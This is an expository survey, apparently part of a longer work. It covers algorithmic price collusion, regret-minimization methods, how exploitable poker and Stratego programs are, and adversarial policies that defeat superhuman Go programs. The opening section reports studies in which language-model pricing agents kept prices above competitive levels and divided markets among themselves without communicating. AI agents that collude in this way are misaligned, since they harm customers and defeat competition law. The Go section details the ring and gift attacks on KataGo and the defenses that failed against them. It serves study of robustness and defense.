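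High prices don't always come from learned retaliation. Hartline describes simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which Q-learning programs had no memory of past prices and so couldn't learn to punish a price cut. Prices were competitive when the programs were given the profit that every possible price would have earned. When they were given only the profit from the price they had charged, prices stayed high, because the programs treated a changing market as fixed and so misestimated the profit from other prices. Both learned retaliation and error can therefore keep agents away from the one-shot equilibrium. Retaliation may be an equilibrium of the repeated game, as the folk theorem allows, but error leaves profit for a seller who understands the market better.

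Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for effects of pricing software in a real market, German petrol stations. They inferred which stations had adopted the software from abrupt changes in how they set prices. Adoption raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors, and where there were two stations, only if both adopted. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since software that only matched prices to demand better would also have helped stations without competitors. But the researchers couldn't see the algorithms, so they couldn't establish how the software had this effect.

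Language models can produce similar results without any training on the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built from language models reached prices above the competitive level. Hartline groups these agents with the programs that learn to avoid price wars. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which language-model firms with a memory of past rounds divided several product markets among themselves without communicating.

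The outcome varies greatly between models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested the cheapest model from each of four providers in markets where four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. The results below are for markets in which all four sellers used the same model. Monopoly rent is the extra profit available if the sellers priced like a single monopolist.

| Model used by all four sellers | Share of monopoly rent earned |
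|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 72–79% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | none |

The GPT sellers earned no rent, but they weren't competing either. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where further increases reduce profit. Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, made markets more collusive, while adding Claude, which cut its prices when its rivals did, made them less collusive. Because Lee tested only the cheapest models, the experiment doesn't show whether more capable ones collude more.

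Differences between sellers can also make high prices harder to sustain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows that differences in patience have this effect, because an impatient seller cares less about future punishment and has more reason to undercut. A bad result for customers doesn't prove collusion. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) reports a simulated market in which learned prices left customers worse off than the one-shot equilibrium would have, but concludes that its evidence doesn't establish strategic collusion.

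Hartline proposes that regulators test pricing programs for swap regret, which they can estimate from market data without seeing the code. A seller fails the test if it keeps charging a high price when a lower one would have earned more, given what rivals charged, whether the cause is retaliation or error. The test can miss some collusion if the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs, because a collusive price may look competitive for a seller with higher costs.

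## Computed strategies and their measured exploitability

In two-player zero-sum games, a program can find a nearly unexploitable strategy by playing against itself and tracking its regret, which is how much better its other options would have done. Researchers have done this for poker, and related methods have produced programs that beat the best human players at Stratego and other games with hidden information. Those wins don't measure how exploitable the programs are, and nobody can calculate that for the largest games.

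### Three rounds of regret matching

Regret matching is a rule for adjusting a strategy from round to round. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the player first calculates what each action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy. The player then subtracts what their own strategy earned and adds the difference to a running total for that action. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If no total is positive, the player gives every action the same probability.

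Suppose two copies of a program play rock-paper-scissors this way, and both start by always playing rock. Because they follow the same rule from the same start, their strategies are always identical and each earns zero on average. The regret for a gesture is therefore what that gesture would have earned. The numbers below are for rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

| Round | Current strategy | Regret from this round | Total so far |
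|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, +1 | −2, 1, 1 |

After round 1, only paper has a positive total, so both copies switch to paper. Scissors would have won round 2, but this only brings its total back to zero, so both copies play paper again. After round 3, paper and scissors have equal totals, so both copies mix the two evenly in round 4.

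If the calculation continues, the copies play only scissors in rounds 6 and 7 and return to only rock in rounds 12 and 13. The current strategy never settles on the equal mix. The three totals always add up to zero, so at least one is negative and the current strategy leaves out at least one gesture. An opponent who knew the current strategy could win at least 1/3 a round from it on average.

The average of the strategies used so far is much less exploitable than the current strategy. Over the first 12 rounds, the average is 34% rock, 23% paper and 43% scissors, and the best response, rock, wins 0.20 a round against it. In round 12 the current strategy is always rock, and the best response, paper, wins 1 a round.

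### Why the average strategy converges

The same thing happens in every two-player zero-sum game. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average strategies over a number of rounds. A fixed strategy x′ earns the same against ȳ as it would have earned per round against the column player's actual sequence of strategies. The players' average regrets are therefore:

- row player: [max over x′ of u(x′, ȳ)] − (row player's actual average payoff)
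- column player: (row player's actual average payoff) − [min over y′ of u(x̄, y′)]

Adding the two players' average regrets cancels the actual payoff and leaves NashConv(x̄, ȳ), the sum of the exploitabilities of the average strategies x̄ and ȳ. So if both average regrets shrink to zero, the average strategies become unexploitable.

Regret matching makes the regrets shrink because of how it sets the probabilities. In any round, a strategy's regrets weighted by its own probabilities add up to zero. The probabilities are proportional to the positive regret totals, so the new regrets weighted by those totals also add up to zero. The sum of the squares of the positive totals can therefore grow each round by at most the sum of the squares of the new regrets. In the rock-paper-scissors example that is at most 2, so after T rounds no total can exceed √(2T), and the average strategy's exploitability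 is at most √(2/T). This limit is 0.14 after 100 rounds and 0.014 after 10,000, although in practice convergence is often faster.

### From rock-paper-scissors to poker

Poker has far too many pure strategies for a player to keep a regret total for each one. Even Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards, has more than 10^86 pure strategies, though it has only 288 decision points, or situations as the player sees them (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*). Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) instead runs regret matching separately at each decision point. The regrets at these points put an upper limit on the regret of the whole strategy, so if they all shrink, the average strategy becomes unexploitable. The memory required grows with the number of decision points, not the number of strategies.

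A decision in Kuhn poker, which has only a jack, a queen and a king, illustrates the calculation. Each player puts in one chip and receives a card. Suppose the first player has the queen and passes, and the opponent bets another chip. Folding loses 1, while calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. If the opponent's current strategy is to bet every time with the king and one time in four with the jack, the two actions have these values:

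- Call: (1 × −2) + (1/4 × 2) = −1.5
- Fold: (1 × −1) + (1/4 × −1) = −1.25

These values leave out the probability of the deal, which is the same for both of the opponent's possible cards, and the probability that the first player passes with a queen. Leaving out the second probability makes the values "counterfactual", meaning they are calculated as if the player always acted to reach this point. The program therefore keeps learning about situations that its current strategy avoids. Here folding is better, so its regret total rises relative to calling's. If the opponent bluffed with half of their jacks, calling would be worth −1 and folding −1.5, and the totals would move the other way. The two actions are equally good when the opponent bluffs with one jack in three, which is the equilibrium frequency.

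Oskari Tammelin's CFR+ is a faster version of the algorithm. It resets negative regret totals to zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time can be used again as soon as it does well. In the rock-paper-scissors example, rock would not have to make up a deficit of 2 before being played again. Bowling and colleagues also updated every decision point in each iteration, whereas earlier programs had usually sampled a few. They used the current strategy as their solution because they found that in poker, unlike in the example above, its exploitability regularly approached zero. They had also computed an average strategy, but discarded it because it was more exploitable.

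CFR+ worked in practice, but its original proof was flawed. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) explains that the proof used the link between regret and exploitability described above, which requires both players to update at the same time, while CFR+ updates them in turn. With alternating updates, the actual payoffs no longer cancel, and some sequences of updates leave both players with zero regret but highly exploitable strategies. The paper repairs the proof by adding a term for how much each update improves the strategy. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) found that CFR+ does relatively poorly when some actions are very bad mistakes, and presented a variant that outperformed it in every game tested.

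### Self-play with neural networks

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, so a program can't store a regret total for every decision point. Instead, a neural network takes in what the player can see and produces a probability for each move. The network learns by reinforcement learning. It plays against itself, and the training procedure shifts probability towards moves that led to wins.

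This brings back the problem of cycling, because a network represents only the current strategy. Averaging all past strategies would take extra storage or computation and introduce new errors. Researchers have found that regularization, which rewards the network for randomizing or penalizes it for straying too far from a reference strategy, can often prevent cycling.

A simplified calculation for rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. Suppose both players use the same strategy, close to the equal mix, and after each round they change the probability of each gesture by

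step size × [payoff of the gesture − pull × (its probability − 1/3)]

The payoffs push the strategy at right angles to the direction of the equal mix, so without the pull it circles and slowly spirals outwards. The pull draws it back in. In each round, the distance from the equal mix is multiplied by √[(1 − step size × pull)² + 3 × (step size)²], which gives these results:

| Step size | Pull | Distance from the equal mix, per round |
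|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | grows by 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | shrinks by 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | grows by 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | shrinks by 0.08% |

In rock-paper-scissors, the pull happens to be towards the equilibrium, so it could stay strong forever. In most games, the equilibrium is somewhere else, and a permanent pull would keep the players from reaching it. The training procedure therefore has to weaken the pull over time. The last two rows of the table show that a weaker pull requires smaller steps.

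Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. They began with strong regularization and large updates and reduced both during training. When they reduced the regularization too slowly, the program stayed weak. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first but then almost stopped randomizing, lost much of its ability to learn, and was often easy to exploit.

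### Exact best responses

To measure a strategy's exploitability exactly, researchers fix the strategy and compute a best response to it. At every decision point, the best responder uses the fixed strategy's actions so far to work out how likely each hidden hand is, then chooses the action with the highest average payoff. This usually requires going through the whole game tree, starting from the end.

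Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes, has about 3 × 10^14 decision points. Researchers long thought computing a best response in it was impractical, until a 2011 method used poker's structure to speed up the calculation. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues presented Cepheus, a strategy for the game that took 4,800 processor cores 68.5 days to compute. Its exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g).

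Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially solved" because a human lifetime of play is too short to tell Cepheus from a perfect player. They imagined an opponent who plays the best response for 12 hours a day for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour. Over those 61 million hands, luck would typically move the average result by about 0.64 mbb/g, so the opponent would have roughly a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind. The calculation also put the game's value to the dealer at between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g.

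They then had earlier programs play about two million hands each against Cepheus and compared the results with each program's exploitability. All figures are in mbb/g.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, yet a best response would have won 235 mbb/g from it, several times the 50 that a professional typically hopes to win from a weaker opponent. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus but was nearly twice as exploitable, because its designers had solved a more detailed version of the game in separate pieces, which doesn't guarantee low exploitability. The results of Hyperborean 2011 and CFR-BR against Cepheus are too close to distinguish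 statistically, although one is almost three times as exploitable as the other. The programs became both stronger and less exploitable over the years, but match results alone gave a poor idea of how exploitable any of them was.

Cepheus also played visitors to a public website. Of those who had played at least 500 hands, the weakest fifth lost 225 mbb/g to it and the strongest fifth lost 87. Cepheus won without trying to exploit anyone, because poker gives players many chances to make outright mistakes.

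Exact measurement has also changed how researchers see self-play. For *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five large games and used it to compare learning methods over more than 7,000 training runs. No specialized method based on CFR or on collections of past strategies outperformed the generic reinforcement learning methods. Researchers had built the specialized methods because many believed that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in games with hidden information.

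### A simple exploiter in no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and the two-player game has more than 10^160 decision points. Programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition used a much smaller version of the game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. They solved this version with a form of CFR and treated each of the opponent's bets as the nearest allowed size.

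Computing an exact best response is infeasible for a game this large, so Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used a substitute that takes less computation, called local best response. It uses what the tested program would do with every possible hand to calculate the exact probability that the program holds each one. It then looks only one action ahead, assuming that nobody will bet again afterwards.

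For example, suppose the pot contains 10 chips, local best response doesn't need to put in any chips to stay in, and its chance of having the better hand is 55%. Checking is worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. Now suppose that the opponent would fold 40% of the time to a bet of 10, and that local best response would win 45% of the time if the opponent called. Betting is then worth

(0.4 × 10) + 0.6 × [(0.45 × 20) − (0.55 × 10)] = 6.1

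so it bets. Since it plays by the ordinary rules, it can't win more on average than a true best response would. Its winnings are therefore a lower limit on the program's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs, including the second- and third-placed entrants from the 2016 competition. The table shows how much local best response won against them with 56 betting options to choose from. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 1 big blind in one seat and half a big blind in the other, an average of 750 mbb/g.

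| Program | Betting in all four rounds | Betting only in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

All four programs lost at least four times as much to local best response as they would have by folding every hand. The top three programs of 2016 had finished less than 24 mbb/g apart in their matches against each other. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to local best response.

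Researchers disagree about the cause of this exploitability. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes it to translating bets that the simplified game doesn't contain. Lisý and Bowling attribute it more to the grouping of hands. Their evidence for these four programs is fairly strong, because local best response kept most of its profit when limited to bet sizes that needed little or no translation. But translation was the main weakness of another program they tested, which distinguished every hand but allowed only four actions. That program lost 2,403 mbb/g when local best response used other bet sizes.

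### Why failing to find an exploit proves little

Both columns in the last table come from the same exploiter, local best response, playing the same programs. Hyperborean 2013 appears eight times as exploitable in the second column only because local best response waited longer before betting. When local best response could bet early, it often put in large amounts before it had learned much about the opponent's hand, or drove the opponent out while the pot was still small. A researcher using only the first version would have concluded that Hyperborean was less exploitable than folding every hand.

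In one case, local best response failed to detect that a strategy was exploitable. When Lisý and Bowling restricted both sides to the same four actions, the program that distinguished every hand beat local best response by 536 mbb/g, but an exact calculation for the restricted game showed that a true best response would have won 90 mbb/g against the program.

Learning the best response can give better estimates. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, finding a best response is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because the opponent doesn't adapt. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, introduced a method called ISMCTS-BR that trains a neural network for this purpose and combines it with a search through possible moves. Like local best response, it uses the opponent's strategy to calculate how likely each hidden hand is. They checked it against simple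 limit hold'em players for whom the exact answer is known (the figures are in mbb/g, added over both seats):

| Opponent | Local best response | Learned best response | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,310 | 2,270 | 2,330 |
| Plays at random | 5,690 | 7,960 | 8,800 |

The learned exploiter won 90% of the maximum possible against the random player, while local best response won 65%. It also works in games other than poker, and it exploited strong programs modelled on AlphaZero. Other researchers have since used the same principle to attack superhuman Go programs. But the method has to train a new exploiter for each opponent, using well over a hundred specialized chips, and its result is only a lower limit on how exploitable the opponent is. If the exploiter doesn't win, the opponent may be hard to exploit, or the training may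 have been too short or failed to find a winning strategy. Good results against simple players don't rule out a training failure, because their weaknesses are the easiest to find.

### Ataraxos in Stratego

Ataraxos is one of the strongest recent programs for a game too large for exploitability to be measured exactly. It trained by playing 163 million games against itself, which cost a few thousand dollars. Before each move, it uses a second neural network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out possible continuations and adjusts its strategy.

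Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos in a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. The series lasted three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to prepare between games. He knew Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he earned an extra $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this arrangement a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending the 2025 world championship. A version for Barrage Stratego, which uses 8 pieces a side, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the top four players.

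These results are evidence of robustness because a skilled, motivated opponent was looking for weaknesses in a program that couldn't adapt. A program with an obvious flaw would probably have done worse as the series went on. The 40 demonstration games add some variety in opponents and styles, though those players had much less chance to study the program.

These results don't measure exploitability, however. A best response would know the probability of every move Ataraxos might make in every position, whereas Niemeijer could only guess at these from 20 games. The series is also too short to estimate his chance of winning precisely. If that chance was the same in each game, one win in 20 is consistent with a chance of about 20%. Even the exact figure would only be a lower limit on what a best response could achieve, and the gap can be large. The Hyperborean program lost 19 mbb/g to Cepheus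 but 441 to a best response.

Ataraxos may also be exploitable through the network it uses to guess hidden pieces. That network learned from games Ataraxos played against itself, so its guesses may be wrong against an opponent who arranges or moves pieces in an unusual way. Sokota and colleagues trained the network in a way intended to help it cope with unfamiliar play, and the games against people suggest that it does, but an opponent trained specifically to mislead it would be a harder test.

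### Obscuro and Generals.io

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game. Before each move, Obscuro samples a few hundred of the positions that fit what it has seen, builds a small game from them and computes an approximate equilibrium of that game. It beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4 in a match held over two days, which let the human analyze the first ten games overnight.

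Several of Obscuro's shortcuts give up theoretical guarantees. It plays the current strategy from its version of CFR, although only the average of the strategies is proven to converge. It also leaves out some positions that could matter, and it randomizes among at most three moves. The limit on randomizing made it much stronger, and it scored 70% in a 1,000-game match against a copy without the limit. But Lisý and Bowling expected the winner of the 2016 poker competition to be highly exploitable because it had also cut back its randomizing, though they couldn't test it.

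Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play it using ordinary reinforcement learning and a reward for randomizing. The program always trained against its latest version, but for real games the researchers averaged the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training steps. The averaged network usually beat the latest one. The researchers suspect that it retains responses to styles of play that the latest version no longer encounters. The proof for regret matching doesn't apply here, because averaging a network's parameters is not the same as averaging its strategies.

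The program played on the public ladder for two months without further training and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Anyone could watch recordings of its games, which gave regular opponents more material to study than Niemeijer had. But they could look for its weaknesses only by watching and playing, without access to its probabilities or the millions of practice games that a trained adversary could use.

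## Adversaries trained to beat superhuman Go programs

Go is a good test of whether strength makes a program hard to exploit, because the best programs are far stronger than any human. The players' interests are exactly opposed and both can see the whole board, so an unexploitable program wouldn't need to randomize. The players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

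In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their best adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it loses to human amateurs.

### How the adversary trained

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, KataGo uses this network to explore possible continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Search is measured in visits, each of which adds about one position to the exploration. Without search, the version that Wang and colleagues attacked plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

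The adversary was a similar program, but it trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. Its network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full-strength program, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more.

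The adversary also searched ahead, so it had to predict KataGo's replies. In self-play, a program can predict the other side's moves with its own network, because the other side is a copy of itself. The adversary instead used KataGo's network for KataGo's turns. This required running KataGo on any position, but not inspecting the network's internal numbers. The predictions were imperfect because they left out KataGo's own search. Including it would have multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo used, and the predictions worked well enough without it.

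A program trained for longer than KataGo might beat it simply by playing better Go, which wouldn't reveal a particular weakness. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues tracked the computing power they used and also tested the adversary against human players.

### Passing too early

The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and leaves a few stones scattered in KataGo's area. Then it passes, and KataGo passes too, which ends the game.

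Two human players would agree that the adversary's scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won. But under the computer rules used in the experiment, KataGo had to capture those stones before it could count the empty points around them. It had not, so it scored nothing for those areas, and the adversary won with its corner.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted KataGo's passing was a real weakness, since it only matters under computer rules. But KataGo had trained mostly under those rules, so passing was a mistake in the game it had learned. The mistake was also easy to fix. Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

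### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. This adversary builds a group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. That estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

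The attack also works without the patch. These are the results against the original KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The last two percentages are each based on just 50 games, so they could be off by more than ten percentage points.

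These win rates give a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each color equally often, the value of the game is zero. At 4,096 visits, KataGo averages 0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946 per game, so its exploitability is at least 0.946. The maximum is 1, which is the exploitability of always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors.

The adversary didn't achieve this by being good at Go. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

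Other superhuman programs share the weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, so an opponent that loses to amateurs should lose to it every time.

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help on a public server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that the team didn't run. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs. The attack is therefore a general strategy that people can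 learn, and doesn't depend on a particular sequence of moves or a quirk of one network.

### Three attempted defenses

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of protecting Go programs. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a defense built to stop one attack may not stop others.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun using the first defense. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions containing rings, and this share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 visits, but after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo was still vulnerable in December 2023 and May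 2024, after more than twice as much training with the ring positions.

One of the adversaries also found a different weakness, which it exploits with what is called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and then needs to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives.

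In the second defense, KataGo and an adversary took turns training for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary, trained with 26% of the computing power used for the final version, still won 42% of its games against that version at 65,536 visits.

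Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% of the final version's computing power and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. Earlier Go programs mostly used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighboring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, puts the new program just short of superhuman strength at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it still lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo's convolutional network, won 2.5%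 of its games against the new program at 512 visits.

The table shows some of the results for newly trained adversaries:

| Defended program | Type of attack | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
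| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The table can't be used to rank the defenses, because the adversaries differed in their training as well as in the opponents they faced. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the adversary that won 65% against the December 2023 version won only 27% when that version used 65,536 visits. The May 2024 version faced a different adversary, so the results don't show that KataGo had become more vulnerable by then.

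The defenses did increase the computing power needed for attacks. Tseng and colleagues also found that training a program to resist any one fixed attack takes little. During the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. The researchers suggest that a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, which would require a more efficient way of finding them.

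### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since changed to transformer networks. According to its training log, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and self-play began switching to them in late August. They are stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks, according to the log, but it contains no report of tests against trained adversaries. The earlier vision transformer was vulnerable, so the change of network is not in itself a reason to think that KataGo is now safe. Its rising ratings are not a reason either, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which may all share the same weakness.

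In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game, Shin opened with a long standard sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up.

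Even a perfect player could lose from 17 points behind, so this match doesn't show that KataGo is exploitable. Pelrine's win is much stronger evidence, because he gave his opponent nine stones instead of receiving two.

### Why self-play leaves the weakness in place

A program that learns by self-play trains only on the kinds of positions that arise in its own games. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the work on defenses, KataGo's developer explains that rings are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn how to handle them. What it learns from ordinary fights between large groups doesn't carry over well enough.

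Suppose a ring decides one self-play game in 100,000, and KataGo misjudges the ring each time. KataGo's current training run has produced about 106 million games, so around 1,000 would contain the mistake. Correcting it would change the result of at most one game in 100,000, which would hardly affect KataGo's measured strength. But an adversary that can create a ring in every game can make this mistake decide all of them.

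Self-play may also fail to correct the mistake when a ring does appear. Both sides use the same network, so if it misjudges the ring as safe, the side that could capture it is unlikely to try. The ring then survives, which seems to confirm that it was safe. Tseng and colleagues similarly suspect that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration. They identified self-play as the likely cause after ruling out convolutional networks, but didn't test it directly. One test would be to train an equally strong program against a varied population of opponents and see whether adversaries could still beat it.

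This explanation fits the theory of games with perfect information. An unexploitable player needs a good enough reply in every position an opponent can bring about, including those that follow strange or bad moves. Two copies of a program could play perfectly against each other and still lose to an opponent who plays unusual moves. Counterfactual regret minimization reduces this problem by covering situations that the current strategy avoids, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many to check one by one.

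Strong programs also fail in unusual positions when no adversary is involved. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a famous Go problem, Igo Hatsuyoron 120, whose highly unusual shapes caused earlier programs, including a version of KataGo, to miss many of the key moves.

KataGo continued to lose after it had trained on many rings, so their rarity doesn't fully explain the weakness. Rings differ in size, in how much space they enclose and in whether the groups inside and outside them are safe, and these features can combine in a huge number of ways. Each adversary probably finds only one or two of the combinations that KataGo handles badly, so learning to resist that adversary leaves many others. People easily understand the attack and can easily teach novices to defend against it, so the network must also be poor at generalizing from the examples it has seen.

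The gift attack seems to have a somewhat different cause. In ordinary games, the shape it relies on is usually harmless, and it almost never matters which version of the rule against repetition is used. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule does. His best guess is that the network has learned a pattern that is nearly always right and misses the exception. The mistake plays out within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings.

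### Do cycles disappear as players improve?

In 2020 Czarnecki and colleagues argued that many real games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is how much strategies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The cycles shrink toward the top, so upsets by weaker players should become rarer as skill increases. Wang and colleagues point out that, if this is right, self-play might run into cycles early in training, but a program as strong as KataGo should mostly be past them.

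The Go results contradict that prediction, since the cycle of adversary, KataGo and amateur includes one of the strongest players in the world. They don't necessarily contradict a narrower version of the theory, in which cycles shrink among players of similarly high skill, because the adversary is a poor player by ordinary standards. But even if the narrower version is true, a strong program may still be exploitable, because exploitability depends on every possible opponent, including weak ones.

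Records of ordinary games can't settle the matter either. A large collection of chess games might show that strong players form fewer cycles, but it would contain few opponents who play badly in general but well against one particular player. Go had such records too, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo, which had been public since 2019. Yet Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before.

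The cycles must vanish at perfect play, because no one can beat a perfect player more often than the value of the game allows. KataGo's losses show that a program can be far stronger than humans and still be far from perfect. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that worked against an early version of KataGo worked poorly against later versions, and that an attack against the latest version worked poorly against the early one. This suggests that KataGo lost some weaknesses and gained others as training made it stronger.

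### Frozen opponents, query access and deeper search

In the experiments, KataGo couldn't adapt when it began losing, whereas a person who lost several games to the same trick would probably change their play. A fixed opponent is still relevant because companies and researchers often release programs that don't learn during use, and exploitability is by definition a property of a fixed strategy. KataGo also changed between experiments, and the attackers found new versions of the attack. These experiments don't rule out a program that learns as quickly as its attackers. Tseng and colleagues suggest future work on defenses that update during play.

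The adversary could also run KataGo's network on any position, which a normal opponent can't do. This access was important for finding the weakness, which years of ordinary play had not revealed. Pelrine didn't need the access to exploit the weakness, because he won using only what he had learned from the recorded games. The lower win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo show that an adversary loses much of its advantage when it can't train against its actual opponent. But keeping a program secret may not protect it if an attacker can practice on a similar one.

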